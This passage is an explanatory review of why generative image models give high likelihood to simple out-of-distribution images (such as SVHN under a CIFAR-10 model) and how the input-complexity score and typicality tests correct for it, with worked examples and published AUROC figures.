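# Correcting likelihood scores for out-of-distribution detection: input complexity and WAIC

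## How is likelihood used to detect unfamiliar inputs, and how does it fail?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising that an input comes from a different source than a machine-learning model's training data. Inputs from the same source as the training data are called in-distribution. Detection is needed because most models return an answer for any input. For example, a classifier of animals and vehicles will label a photograph of a house number as an animal or vehicle, often with high confidence, unless a detector filters out the photograph first.

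Some detectors use a generative model, which learns the probability distribution of its training data and can assign a likelihood to any new input. They flag inputs with low likelihood as unfamiliar. In 2018 several research groups found this method unreliable because generative models of images often assign higher likelihood to simple pictures from an unrelated source than to pictures like those in their training set. Two early corrections for this fault became standard baselines. The input-complexity score subtracts an image's compressed size from the number of bits the generative model would need to encode it. WAIC (the Watanabe-Akaike information criterion) penalises inputs whose likelihoods differ across several separately trained models.

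### The task and Bishop's rule

In *WAIC, but Why?*, Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018) define the problem as deciding, from a single input drawn from an unknown distribution q(x), whether q(x) is the same as the training distribution p(x). They concede that this looks ill-posed, since one sample reveals little about a distribution. However, a model that serves anonymous users over the internet ordinarily faces this problem, because each user may send just one request.

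The input has no label, and the developer has no examples of outliers. With such examples, the developer could train a classifier to separate outliers from normal data, but someone would have to specify the outliers at training time. Choi and colleagues call this a severe flaw when anomalies are rare, such as medical seizures, or when an adversary will create them later.

In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994), Christopher Bishop proposed fitting a density model to the training inputs, picking a threshold, and flagging any new input whose density falls below it. Companies hesitated to rely on neural networks because nobody could show that a trained network would keep giving reliable outputs in routine use, and novel inputs were an important potential source of error.

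The reasoning behind the rule is easy to accept. A network has had few examples to learn from in sparsely populated regions of the input space, so its outputs there deserve little trust. A density model seems the right instrument for finding those regions, because its total probability must come to one. Training raises the density around the training examples, and has to take it away from somewhere else. (This budget argument only holds for the space as a whole. It does not guarantee a low density for any particular foreign image, and that gap turned out to matter.)

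Researchers long doubted that they could model the density of images and audio well enough to apply the low-likelihood rule to them, according to *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019). Better generative models removed that doubt. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) reports that by 2017 a workshop panel on approximate Bayesian inference was recommending the idea again. Recent work still uses it. The review *Machine Learning* (2025) states that OOD data are expected to have low density, then describes how this expectation can fail. *FlowGuard* (2026), a method for catching attempts to copy the intrusion detectors of energy systems, flags queries whose likelihood falls below the range of legitimate ones, but warns that the direction of the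 test needs calibrating for the data and model at hand.

### Where the likelihoods come from

An autoregressive model computes the exact likelihood of an image as a product, p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) and so on, where each factor is the predicted probability of one colour value given the values before it. In PixelCNN++ (Salimans, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017), a convolutional network makes these predictions from the pixels above and to the left.

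A normalizing flow gets there by a different route. It is an invertible function, built from many small invertible steps, that turns an image x into a vector z of the same size. Training shapes the function so that these vectors follow a simple distribution, typically a standard Gaussian, whose density is easy to compute. The density of the image then follows from the change-of-variables formula:

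log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(dz/dx)|

The last term, the log-determinant, measures how much the function stretches or squeezes space around x. Glow (Kingma and Dhariwal, 2018) uses steps whose determinants take little computation, and it became the usual model for testing likelihood-based detection.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) generates an image from a hidden code. Computing the image's exact likelihood would require adding up the contributions of every code that might have produced it, which is not feasible for a realistic network. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, instead derive a lower bound on the log-likelihood and train the model to raise it. The gap between this bound and the true log-likelihood can vary from image to image.

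*Flow Matching for Generative Modeling*, by Lipman and colleagues (2022), introduced flow matching, the most recent of these methods. It also uses an invertible map between images and Gaussian noise, but the map is a continuous motion. A network learns a velocity for every position and moment, and following the velocities carries a noise sample to an image. In the version that Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) train in *The Signal in the Noise*, each training step takes a noise sample Z, an image X and a random point on the straight line between them, and moves the network's output at that point towards X − Z. As the history *Image Generation Models* (2026) explains, this avoids running an equation solver during training. At test time, a solver traces the image back to its noise vector, where the Gaussian density is known. Correcting that density for the expansion or contraction along the path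 gives an exact log-likelihood, up to the solver's numerical error.

### Bits per dimension and AUROC

The log-likelihood of an input is the logarithm of the probability or density that the trained model gives it. For images this number is large and awkward, so most papers convert it to bits per dimension by dividing the negative base-2 log-likelihood by the number of values in the input, which is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 for a 32×32 colour image. Lower bits per dimension mean higher likelihood.

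The negative log-likelihood, measured in bits, is the length of the code that an ideal compressor would assign to the image if it used the model's probabilities. Ordinary image files use 8 bits for each colour value before compression, so 8 bits per dimension means no compression. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, Kingma and Dhariwal report 3.35 bits per dimension for Glow, and Salimans and colleagues report 2.92 for PixelCNN++.

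Those averages measure how well a model fits its own kind of data, not how well it separates that data from anything else. In *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) had already shown that average log-likelihood and the visual quality of samples are largely independent in high dimensions, and urged researchers to evaluate a generative model directly on its intended application.

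The usual measure of OOD detection is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher OOD score than a random in-distribution input. Perfect separation gives 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the ranking is reversed. Because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, results are comparable across methods whose scores have different scales.

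An invented example shows what a very low AUROC means. Suppose a model codes four in-distribution images at 2.6, 3.3, 3.6 and 4.0 bits per dimension, and three OOD images at 2.1, 2.4 and 2.8. Bishop's rule uses bits per dimension directly as the OOD score. Of the 12 possible pairs of one in-distribution and one OOD image, the OOD image has the higher score in only one (2.8 against 2.6), so the AUROC is 1/12, or about 0.08. This is far worse than guessing at random, but the scores are still informative because they tend to rank the two groups in reverse order.

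### The test pairs

Most experiments in this literature use the same few image datasets. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels in ten categories of animals and vehicles. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) has 32×32 colour images of house-number digits cropped from Google Street View. CelebA has over 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, which researchers shrink to 32×32 for these comparisons. MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (clothing) have greyscale images of 28×28 pixels, or 784 values per image.

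Each experiment uses two of these sets. "Trained on CIFAR-10, tested on SVHN", or CIFAR-10→SVHN for short, means that the model is trained only on CIFAR-10 and the OOD inputs come from SVHN. The in-distribution inputs are normally held-out CIFAR-10 images, though Serrà and colleagues use the training images. The reverse test, SVHN→CIFAR-10, has a very different outcome.

### The 2018 discovery

Nalisnick and colleagues trained two Glow models, one on CIFAR-10 and the other on FashionMNIST, each small enough to fit on one graphics processor. For each model, they then measured the average bits per dimension of held-out images from the same dataset and of images from a different one.

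| Training set | Held-out images, same set | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| FashionMNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |

In both cases the unfamiliar images received higher likelihoods than the familiar ones, by over one bit per dimension. Across the 3,072 values of a colour image, the CIFAR-10 gap adds up to about 3,300 bits. In the same experiments, a Glow trained on SVHN needs 2.057 bits per dimension for new SVHN images. The CIFAR-10 model, which was not trained on house numbers, encodes them with only a third of a bit more per dimension.

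The log-likelihood histograms show the whole SVHN set shifted towards higher values, so a few unusual images cannot account for these averages. Stopping training earlier or later would not have helped, because the curves for SVHN and CIFAR-10 never crossed. Nalisnick and colleagues saw the same reversal with a PixelCNN (the predecessor of PixelCNN++) and a VAE. They also saw it when they tested SVHN images on Glow models trained on CelebA or on ImageNet, a large and varied photograph collection. The extreme case was a uniform grey image, which the CIFAR-10 model encoded at 0.589 bits per dimension, far fewer than for any set of real photographs in the comparison.

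Choi and colleagues found the CIFAR-10→SVHN reversal independently in the same year, as did Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Dietterich. The latter group's remedy was to show the model a supplementary set of outliers during training, which drops the assumption that no outliers are available. Serrà and colleagues later measured raw likelihood on a wider range of out-of-distribution datasets. The table gives AUROCs from both groups that published them, with negative log-likelihood as the OOD score.

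| Trained on → tested on | Model | AUROC | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | Glow | 0.075 | Choi and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | Glow and PixelCNN++ (same value) | 0.083 | Serrà and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 → MNIST | Glow | 0.001 | Serrà and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 → CelebA | Glow | 0.756 | Choi and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 → CelebA | Glow | 0.621 | Serrà and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 → random noise | Glow | 1.000 | Serrà and colleagues |
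| FashionMNIST → MNIST | VAE | 0.423 | Choi and colleagues |
| MNIST → FashionMNIST | VAE | 1.000 | Choi and colleagues |

Two groups using quite different architectures report AUROCs for SVHN that agree to within 0.01. Results for other dataset pairs vary more. Two Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 differ by more than 0.13 on CelebA. On FashionMNIST→MNIST, Nalisnick and colleagues found a clear reversal with Glow, but the VAE that Choi and colleagues used scores only a little below chance. AUROC therefore depends on the model as well as the pair of datasets, and small differences between papers should not carry much weight.

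### What likelihood already gets right

The same table contains two perfect scores. One is for random noise, which is very easy to detect. The CIFAR-10 Glow model of Nalisnick and colleagues needed 15.773 bits per dimension to encode it, nearly twice as many as storing it uncompressed would take. The other is for a model trained on MNIST, which rejects images of clothing without a mistake, although a model trained on clothing cannot reject MNIST.

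This asymmetry is general. Nalisnick and colleagues reversed both of their original pairs and found that a Glow trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 images lower likelihood than SVHN images, as Bishop's rule requires, and that a Glow trained on MNIST gives FashionMNIST images lower likelihood than MNIST images. The pattern persists in newer models. In 2026, Bomatter and colleagues measured 0.105 on CIFAR-10→SVHN and 0.980 on SVHN→CIFAR-10 with flow matching. The unfamiliar images are visibly plainer than the training images in each failing pair and busier in each reversed pair. Researchers disagree about why plainness should raise likelihood.

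Because of this asymmetry, reversing the rule to flag high-likelihood inputs would not solve the problem. It would raise the AUROC on CIFAR-10→SVHN from 0.08 to 0.92, but it would also lower the AUROC for random noise from 1.000 to 0 and the flow matching model's AUROC on SVHN→CIFAR-10 from 0.980 to 0.020. A developer who has no examples of outliers cannot know which kind the model will encounter. A useful correction must therefore rank simple out-of-distribution images below in-distribution ones, while keeping noise, and complex images given to a model trained on simple ones, at the bottom, where raw likelihood already puts them.

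## Why do simple images receive high likelihoods?

Part of the answer is arithmetic and holds for any model. Averaged over images from a source q, the code length under a model p (the negative log-likelihood in bits) splits into two terms:

mean code length = H(q) + KL(q‖p)

The entropy H(q) = −Σ q(x) log₂ q(x) is the mean code length under the best code for q, which is built on q's own probabilities. It is large for varied, unpredictable sources and doesn't depend on the model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log₂ (q(x)/p(x)) is the mean number of extra bits needed when the model's code is used instead. It is zero when p and q are the same and positive otherwise, so it measures how badly the model fits the source. A detector needs only this divergence, but the average negative log-likelihood is the sum of both terms. In *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*,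 Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021) used this decomposition to explain the reversals of 2018 by noting that a source with low entropy can get short codes even from a model that fits it badly.

Suppose a training source produces two plain images with probability 1/8 each and twelve textured images with probability 1/16 each. A model that has learned these probabilities perfectly encodes a plain image in 3 bits and a textured one in 4.

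| Source of test images | Entropy (bits) | KL divergence (bits) | Mean code length (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training source | 3.75 | 0 | 3.75 |
| The two plain images, equally often | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| The twelve textured images, equally often | 3.58 | 0.42 | 4 |

The model fits the plain source worst but gives its images the shortest codes. When code length is the OOD score, an image from this source never scores higher than an in-distribution image, and the two tie in a quarter of pairs. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.125.

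A higher average log-likelihood for out-of-distribution images does not guarantee that most of them score higher than in-distribution images. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to bound how often they do. If the out-of-distribution average is higher by μ, and σ² is the sum of the two groups' variances in log-likelihood, then a random out-of-distribution image has a higher log-likelihood than a random in-distribution one with probability at least 1 − σ²/μ². When μ is much larger than σ, this holds for nearly all pairs.

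The 2018 Glow figures allow a rough estimate of the terms for real images. The CIFAR-10 model needed a third of a bit more per dimension for SVHN images than a model trained on SVHN did. Since no code can average fewer bits than the entropy, the CIFAR-10 model's divergence from SVHN is at least about that much, or 1,020 bits per image. Despite this serious misfit, the model needs more bits for CIFAR-10's own images than for SVHN's, at 3.464 per dimension. Nobody knows how much of the 3.464 is entropy and how much is misfit, because entropy is very hard to estimate in high dimensions. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem left the comparison to future work for that reason.

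The plain images in the toy case belong to the training source, which may not be true of real datasets. House numbers, for example, presumably do not belong to CIFAR-10. If two sources have no images in common, a perfect model of one gives zero probability to the other, so the divergence is infinite and detection by likelihood is perfect. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede this, and conclude that poor model fit may be part of why detection fails in practice.

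### Likelihood and compressed size

Other researchers had already linked the reversals to simplicity experimentally. Serrà and colleagues trained a PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10 and computed the average log-likelihood per dimension of a dozen datasets. Images of a single constant colour scored highest at −0.25, followed by MNIST at −0.55 and SVHN at −1.19. CIFAR-10's own test images scored −2.21, traffic signs −2.51, and random noise scored lowest at −8.22. By eye, the order runs roughly from plain images to busy ones.

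Serrà et al. estimated an image's complexity, L(x), as its size in bits per dimension after lossless compression. This gives an upper bound on its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the image, which no algorithm can compute. Using three compressors (PNG, JPEG2000 and FLIF), they found correlations between L(x) and log-likelihood of −0.90 to −0.96 for models trained on CIFAR-10, and −0.75 to −0.78 for models trained on FashionMNIST. Squaring these correlations shows that a linear relation with compressed size accounts for 81 to 92 per cent of the variation in log-likelihood for CIFAR-10, and 56 to 61 per cent for FashionMNIST.

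These correlations are strong, but the pooled datasets range from constant colours to pure noise, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Serrà and colleagues suggest that compressed size could replace the likelihood and detect out-of-distribution images about equally well. This is right for SVHN, where the AUROC is 0.077 for PNG size and 0.083 for Glow's likelihood. It is less true of CelebA (0.414 for size, 0.621 for likelihood) and traffic signs (0.356 and 0.609). Photographs of faces tend to compress better than CIFAR-10 images, yet they also tend to get lower likelihoods. So the likelihood does contain some information about familiarity, which complexity partly hides, and the input-complexity score depends on this information.

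### Experiments that alter the images

Digits differ from photographs of animals in colour, background and subject as well as in complexity, so a correlation between complexity and likelihood across datasets cannot establish that low complexity causes high likelihood. Testing this requires changing the complexity of images while keeping their other properties as constant as possible.

Serrà and colleagues began with images of uniform random noise, which depict nothing. They averaged each image over square blocks 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 pixels wide, then enlarged it to its original size. Blocks of width 1 leave the noise unchanged, while a block of width 32 makes the whole image one colour. Glow's log-likelihood rose steadily with block width, and PixelCNN++ behaved similarly. Since only the block width differed, Serrà and colleagues attribute the rise to the images becoming simpler.

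This comes closest to varying complexity alone, but averaging also reduces contrast. Values drawn uniformly from 0 to 255 have a standard deviation of about 74, while the average of 1,024 such values has a standard deviation of only 2.3, so the widest blocks produce images close to mid-grey. Some of the rise in likelihood may therefore come from the colours moving towards the middle of the range.

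Other experiments alter real pictures. Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, pooled CIFAR-10 photographs to simplify them and added noise to complicate them. In Glow and two other flows, both terms of the change-of-variables formula rose as the images became simpler. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, went the other way and added slight Gaussian noise to SVHN images, which raises their entropy. As the standard deviation of the noise grew from 0.001 to 0.02, the AUROC of Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA climbed from a low value, and it was close to 1 once the noise passed about 0.01. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is two or three of the 255 brightness steps, too little to hide a digit. (Noise also breaks up the smoothness of a photograph, so this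 experiment does not isolate complexity either.)

Schirrmeister, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, separated an image's subject matter from its surface statistics. A Fourier transform breaks an image into waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). They combined the amplitudes of one image with the phases of another. The mixture looks mostly like the image that supplied the phases, but what it showed had almost no effect on its Glow likelihood, which correlated above 0.8 with that of the image that supplied the amplitudes and below 0.05 with that of the image that supplied the phases.

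The effect also occurs outside images. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) describes a generative model of electroencephalograms, which are recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Resampling smoothed the recordings, and the model consistently gave the smoothed versions higher likelihoods than the unaltered data. It also gave high likelihoods to segments with completely flat channels.

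The bias persists in better image models. Rao and Moyer (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow*, trained rectified flows, the straight-path form of flow matching used in image generators such as Stable Diffusion 3. Among held-out CIFAR-10 images, those with the highest log-likelihood were plain and those with the lowest were busy. Differences between datasets cannot explain this, because all the images come from one dataset. However, the paper supports this pattern only with example images and their compressed sizes. The correlations it reports with compressed size on held-out images, 0.78 to 0.88, are for a prediction error used to identify training images, not for likelihood. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (2026) compares density rankings with measures of image complexity across a wider group of models, including flows, diffusion models, PixelCNN++ and two networks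 that learn image features without generating anything. It concludes that deep networks assign higher densities to simpler images.

### High density and the typical set

The experiments do not show why models assign high likelihoods to simple images. One proposal is that the models are working correctly, and that high density is a poor indicator that an image comes from the training distribution.

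The centre of a standard Gaussian is its densest point, but in high dimensions the region around it has so little volume that samples almost never land there. In 3,072 dimensions, as many as a CIFAR-10 image has, the squared distance of a sample from the centre is the sum of 3,072 squared coordinates, and each square has mean 1 and variance 2. The sum therefore has a mean of 3,072 and a standard deviation of √6,144, or about 78. This puts the distance close to √3,072 ≈ 55.4, with a standard deviation of only 0.7, so nearly every sample lies in a thin shell between 53 and 58. The log-density is a constant minus half the squared distance, so it is about 1,536 nats higher at the centre than in the shell, which is about 2,216 bits, or 0.72 bits per dimension.

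Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, conjectured that house numbers are in a similar position under a CIFAR-10 model. They have high density, but the model never generates anything resembling them. Density should therefore give way to membership of the typical set, which consists of the inputs whose negative log-likelihood lies within a small margin ε of the distribution's entropy. For a batch of M inputs, their test takes the average negative log-likelihood and measures its distance from the entropy, which they estimate from the training data. The threshold comes from applying the same calculation to many random batches of held-out data. With a single input, M = 1, the score is

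T(x) = |−log p(x) − Ĥ|

where Ĥ is the average negative log-likelihood of the training data. An input is suspect if its likelihood is unusual in either direction.

Serrà and colleagues tried this single-input score on Glow trained on CIFAR-10:

| OOD images | AUROC, negative log-likelihood | AUROC, T |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.001 | 0.998 |
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.845 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.689 |
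| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.458 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The test corrects the extreme failures and still detects noise. But it pushes detection of CelebA below chance, because the likelihoods of faces lie closer to the CIFAR-10 average than those of most CIFAR-10 images do. Nalisnick and colleagues' 2019 analysis shows that this weakness is inherent, since the test cannot reliably reject a source whose typical set lies inside the model's. Out-of-distribution images of moderate complexity can easily receive ordinary likelihoods.

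Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, object to the typical-set argument itself. For long sequences from a biased coin that gives a one 75 per cent of the time, the typical set contains sequences with about 75 per cent ones. It excludes the sequence of all ones, although that is the most probable sequence. Replacing one 75/25 sequence in the set with the all-ones sequence gives a set of the same size with slightly more total probability. The typical set's small size and high probability therefore cannot be the reason for calling the all-ones sequence out-of-distribution. What distinguishes the typical set is that its members are nearly equally probable, but Zhang and colleagues see no reason why that should matter for OOD detection.

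They also point out that the proposal assumes the true CIFAR-10 distribution can produce house numbers, since house numbers could not otherwise have high density under it. If it can produce them, no method could perfectly separate house numbers from CIFAR-10 images.

### Predicting pixels from their neighbours

A different explanation starts from what the networks learn. Flows such as Glow and its predecessor RealNVP consist of coupling layers. Each layer splits its input into two parts, often in a checkerboard pattern. A small network reads one part and computes a shift t and a scale s for the other, which then changes as follows:

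y = (x + t) · exp(s)

The layer's contribution to the log-determinant is the sum of the scales, so large scales raise the likelihood through this term. But they also magnify x + t, which pushes the final vector z to where the Gaussian density is low. A large s therefore raises the likelihood overall only if −t closely predicts x. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) conclude in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* that an image gets a high likelihood when the network can predict its masked pixels accurately.

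In most images, neighbouring pixels have similar colours, so a network can predict pixels from their neighbours without recognising what the image shows. When Kirichenko and colleagues inspected a RealNVP trained on FashionMNIST, it predicted the masked pixels of MNIST digits about as well as those of clothes. The model's scale factors, which raise the likelihood when they are large, were largest in backgrounds and patches of even colour, so an image made up mostly of such areas tends to receive a higher likelihood.

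They then masked whole halves of the image to try to stop the model relying on neighbouring pixels. The first layer predicted the missing half poorly, as expected. But later layers reconstructed it almost perfectly, even for digits, because the first layer had encoded information about one half into the other. So the shortcut is not limited to checkerboard masks.

Schirrmeister and colleagues measured how far such local features determine the likelihood of a whole image. They took the difference between each pixel and the average of its immediate neighbours, estimated how common each difference is, and added up the resulting log-probabilities. This crude total had a rank correlation above 0.83 with Glow's likelihood. The likelihoods from small Glow models that had only processed 8×8 patches correlated with it more strongly, at over 0.95. Full Glow models trained separately on CIFAR-10, SVHN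 and other image collections produced likelihoods with rank correlations above 0.96 with one another, so the ranking of images depended little on the training data.

If this explanation is right, a network with a weaker preference for local structure should detect out-of-distribution images better, even if it models the data worse. Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced Glow's convolutions, which work on small neighbourhoods, with fully connected layers and trained the network on FashionMNIST. The fit worsened from 2.9 to 4.8 bits per dimension, but the AUROC against MNIST rose from 0.15 to 0.81.

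That result also shows that entropy can't be the whole explanation. The entropies of MNIST and FashionMNIST don't depend on which network one trains, so the improvement must have come from the divergence terms. Divergence is higher with the fully connected network than with the convolutional one on FashionMNIST, and the increase is even larger on MNIST. Simple sources have an advantage in likelihood because their entropy is low, and convolutional networks preserve that advantage by fitting nearly all natural images fairly well.

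### Where simple images land

Osada and colleagues propose that flows map simple images to vectors z nearer the dense region of the latent space, which for a Gaussian is the centre. They tested five flow designs on pooled noise and on the altered CIFAR-10 photographs, and in all ten combinations simpler images mapped to denser regions. The log-determinant was also higher for simpler images in the three designs where it can vary between inputs.

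In the Gaussian example, samples lie about 55.4 from the centre, in a shell called the typical set. Osada and colleagues confirmed that the latent vectors of held-out CIFAR-10 images lie at about this distance, but those of SVHN images did too. A test that flags vectors outside the shell therefore did no better than guessing on SVHN, with an AUROC of 0.479. When this happens in a flow, the change-of-variables formula implies that the extra likelihood of SVHN images must come from the log-determinant, because their latent vectors are no closer to the Gaussian's peak.

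According to Osada and colleagues, two effects cancel out. An out-of-distribution image would normally land outside the shell, but simplicity moves it inwards, and SVHN's images of house numbers are just simple enough to land on the shell itself. We can't observe where they would have landed without the effect of simplicity, so this explanation could have been made to fit the result, but it also makes a prediction that can be tested. As noise images are made simpler by using larger blocks, they should start outside the shell, cross it, and finish inside, so a shell test should succeed, fail and then succeed again. With blocks 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels wide, the test's AUROC was 1.00, 0.57, 0.37, 0.92, 0.96 and 1.00.

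The mathematical support for the proposal is weaker. Osada and colleagues derive their inequality between complexity and density analytically only for images that follow a simple Gaussian distribution. For other images, they rely on the experiments.

### Are the models simply wrong?

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to estimation error. They think it reasonable to assume that the CIFAR-10 and SVHN distributions share no images, since nobody would expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution even with unlimited samples. Under that assumption, a correct model of CIFAR-10 would give house numbers zero probability, so any model that gives them high likelihoods is mistaken.

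A model can generate convincing pictures and still assign higher likelihoods to images from a foreign source, because the error required can be tiny. Suppose the training source has a million equally probable images, a foreign source has 10,000 others, and a model moves 1 per cent of its probability from the million to the 10,000. Each training image then has probability 0.99 × 10⁻⁶, and each foreign image has 10⁻⁶. Every foreign image is now more likely than every training image, although the model still generates training images 99 per cent of the time and its average negative log-likelihood on them has risen by only about 0.01, from 13.82 to 13.83 natural-log units. With 100 foreign images, the model would need to move only 0.01 per cent of its probability, and the increase would be about 0.0001. The fewer images a source contains, the less misplaced probability it takes to raise them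 all. There are far fewer smooth images than textured ones, which explains why the error would favour simple images.

Song and colleagues (2019) made a related argument in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization*, using a one-dimensional example. They fitted a single Gaussian to data that it cannot describe well, and the fitted curve peaked at zero, a value highly unusual in the data. Maximum-likelihood training penalizes a model severely for assigning low probability to any of the training data, and much less for spreading probability over regions that contain no data.

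In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) conclude instead that the failures of likelihood are not clear evidence of badly calibrated models. Their generalised version of the typical set test worked well with the same kinds of models and in the same evaluations where likelihood had failed. Zhang and colleagues respond to results like these that the test may succeed because it compensates for a known error in the model. Successful detection therefore cannot settle whether the models are badly calibrated.

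The disagreement depends on whether the sources overlap, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is untestable. If the sources do overlap, a better model is not necessarily a better detector. They showed this by treating a published CIFAR-10 Glow as the true source of the data, which made its densities exactly right by definition. It reached an AUROC of 0.96 against CelebA, while a second Glow, only partly trained on samples from the first, reached 0.98.

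Whichever side is right about overlap, the networks can rank these datasets correctly. Kirichenko and colleagues successfully trained flows to give one dataset high likelihood and another low likelihood. Zhang and colleagues did the same with PixelCNN++ and found that in-distribution likelihoods could stay high. Ordinary training does not find such solutions, and training the networks this way requires examples of the outliers in advance.

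## How does the input-complexity score remove the bias?

The input-complexity score needs no examples of outliers, because it corrects the trained network's output without changing the network. Serrà and colleagues, who presented the method at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2020, subtract an image's compressed size from the model's code length. Both the model and the compressor encode a plain image in few bits, so a short code from the model is no longer enough for the image to count as in-distribution.

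### The complexity of a single image

Entropy is a property of a source, but a detector scores one image at a time. The nearest equivalent for a single object is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Grünwald and Vitányi (2004), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, explain that this length is small for regular objects. A very short program can output a million zeros or the first million binary digits of π, even though the digits of π look random. The choice of programming language changes the length by at most a constant, because a translator of fixed length lets a program written in one language run in another.

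Most strings have no short program because there are too few short programs for all of them. At most a fraction 2^(m−n) of n-bit strings have a complexity of m bits or less, so fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by 10 bits.

No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity. If one could, a programmer could use it in a program that checks all strings in order and prints the first whose complexity exceeds a billion bits. This program would be only a few lines longer than the algorithm, and far shorter than a billion bits. That is a contradiction, because no program that short can print a string with that complexity. Trying out every short program doesn't help, since some of them run forever and there is no general way to tell which.

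Upper bounds are easy to get, however. A compressed file together with its decompressor is a program that prints the original, so the shortest program cannot be longer than the two combined. This bound is weak for small images, because a decompressor can easily be larger than the 3,072 bytes of an uncompressed 32×32 colour image. But the decompressor is the same for every image, so its length doesn't affect comparisons between images, and Serrà and colleagues leave it out.

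The bound can also be very loose. A short program containing a pseudo-random number generator and its starting value can produce an image of noise that PNG cannot compress at all. Ordinary compressors find only the regularities that their designers provided for. Different compressors do tend to rank image datasets similarly. *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* (2025) ranked datasets by how far PNG could compress them, repeated this with zip, bzip2, zstd and NumPy's compressed format, and found rank correlations of about 0.80 to 0.95. However, the input-complexity score depends on how many bits a compressor saves on each image, and two compressors can rank datasets identically while saving very different amounts.

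### Computing the score

The procedure has five steps, where d is the number of values in the image:

1. Convert the image to the format the model takes. Serrà and colleagues resize everything to 32×32 pixels with bilinear interpolation, and copy the single channel of a greyscale image three times to imitate colour.
2. Compress the result with a lossless compressor and count the bits, |C(x)|, without the file header.
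3. Divide by d to get the complexity estimate, L(x) = |C(x)|/d.
4. Compute the model's negative log-likelihood in base 2 and divide it by d as well.
5. Subtract the complexity estimate from the result of step 4.

In one line, with p for the trained model:

S(x) = −(1/d) log₂ p(x) − L(x)

A higher S means the image is more likely to be out-of-distribution. The formula needs no tuning, but the developer has to choose a compressor.

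Serrà and colleagues tried three compressors. They ran PNG, the oldest, at its maximum compression level and used the lossless form of JPEG2000, a more modern format. FLIF is the newest, and its developers advertise files up to 53 per cent smaller than JPEG2000's. Dropping the header matters for such small images because the fixed parts of a simple PNG file take up 57 bytes, or about 0.15 bits per dimension at this size. These bytes are the same for every image, so they don't affect the ranking, but they shift the point at which S crosses zero.

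There is also a variant that runs several compressors and keeps the smallest result:

L′(x) = min(L₁(x), L₂(x), …)

In the experiments FLIF nearly always won, so L′ and L gave much the same results. Serrà and colleagues recommend the variant for data where no compressor is clearly best. (Strictly, the file would also need a label to record which compressor produced it. For three compressors that takes two bits, which is negligible.)

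### The compressor as a rival model

Subtracting one code length from another may look like an ad hoc repair, but it amounts to a standard statistical test. The link is the Kraft inequality, which Grünwald and Vitányi describe as the fundamental relationship between codes and probabilities. If a code can be decoded without ambiguity, the sum of 2^(−length) over all its code words is at most 1. Four code words of 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, for instance, give 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1. Any lossless compressor therefore defines a probability for every image,

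p₀(x) = 2^(−|C(x)|)

although these may add up to less than 1 if the code is wasteful. The score then becomes the logarithm of a ratio between two models' probabilities for the same image:

d · S(x) = log₂ [p₀(x) / p(x)]

Serrà and colleagues write the compressor's probability as 2^(−L(x)), but L is a size per dimension, so the exponent should be −d·L(x), where d is the number of dimensions. Without the factor d, every image that compresses to 3 bits per dimension would have probability 1/8, and the probabilities of nine such images would sum to more than 1. The omission doesn't affect the score, but it hides how large the probability ratios are. At S = 0.1, the compressor gives a 32×32 color image about 2³⁰⁷ times the probability that the model does.

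In this reading the compressor, M₀, is a universal model that favours no particular subject, and the trained network, M, is a specialist. Bayes' rule gives the odds that an image came from one or the other:

log₂ [P(M₀|x) / P(M|x)] = d · S(x) + log₂ [P(M₀) / P(M)]

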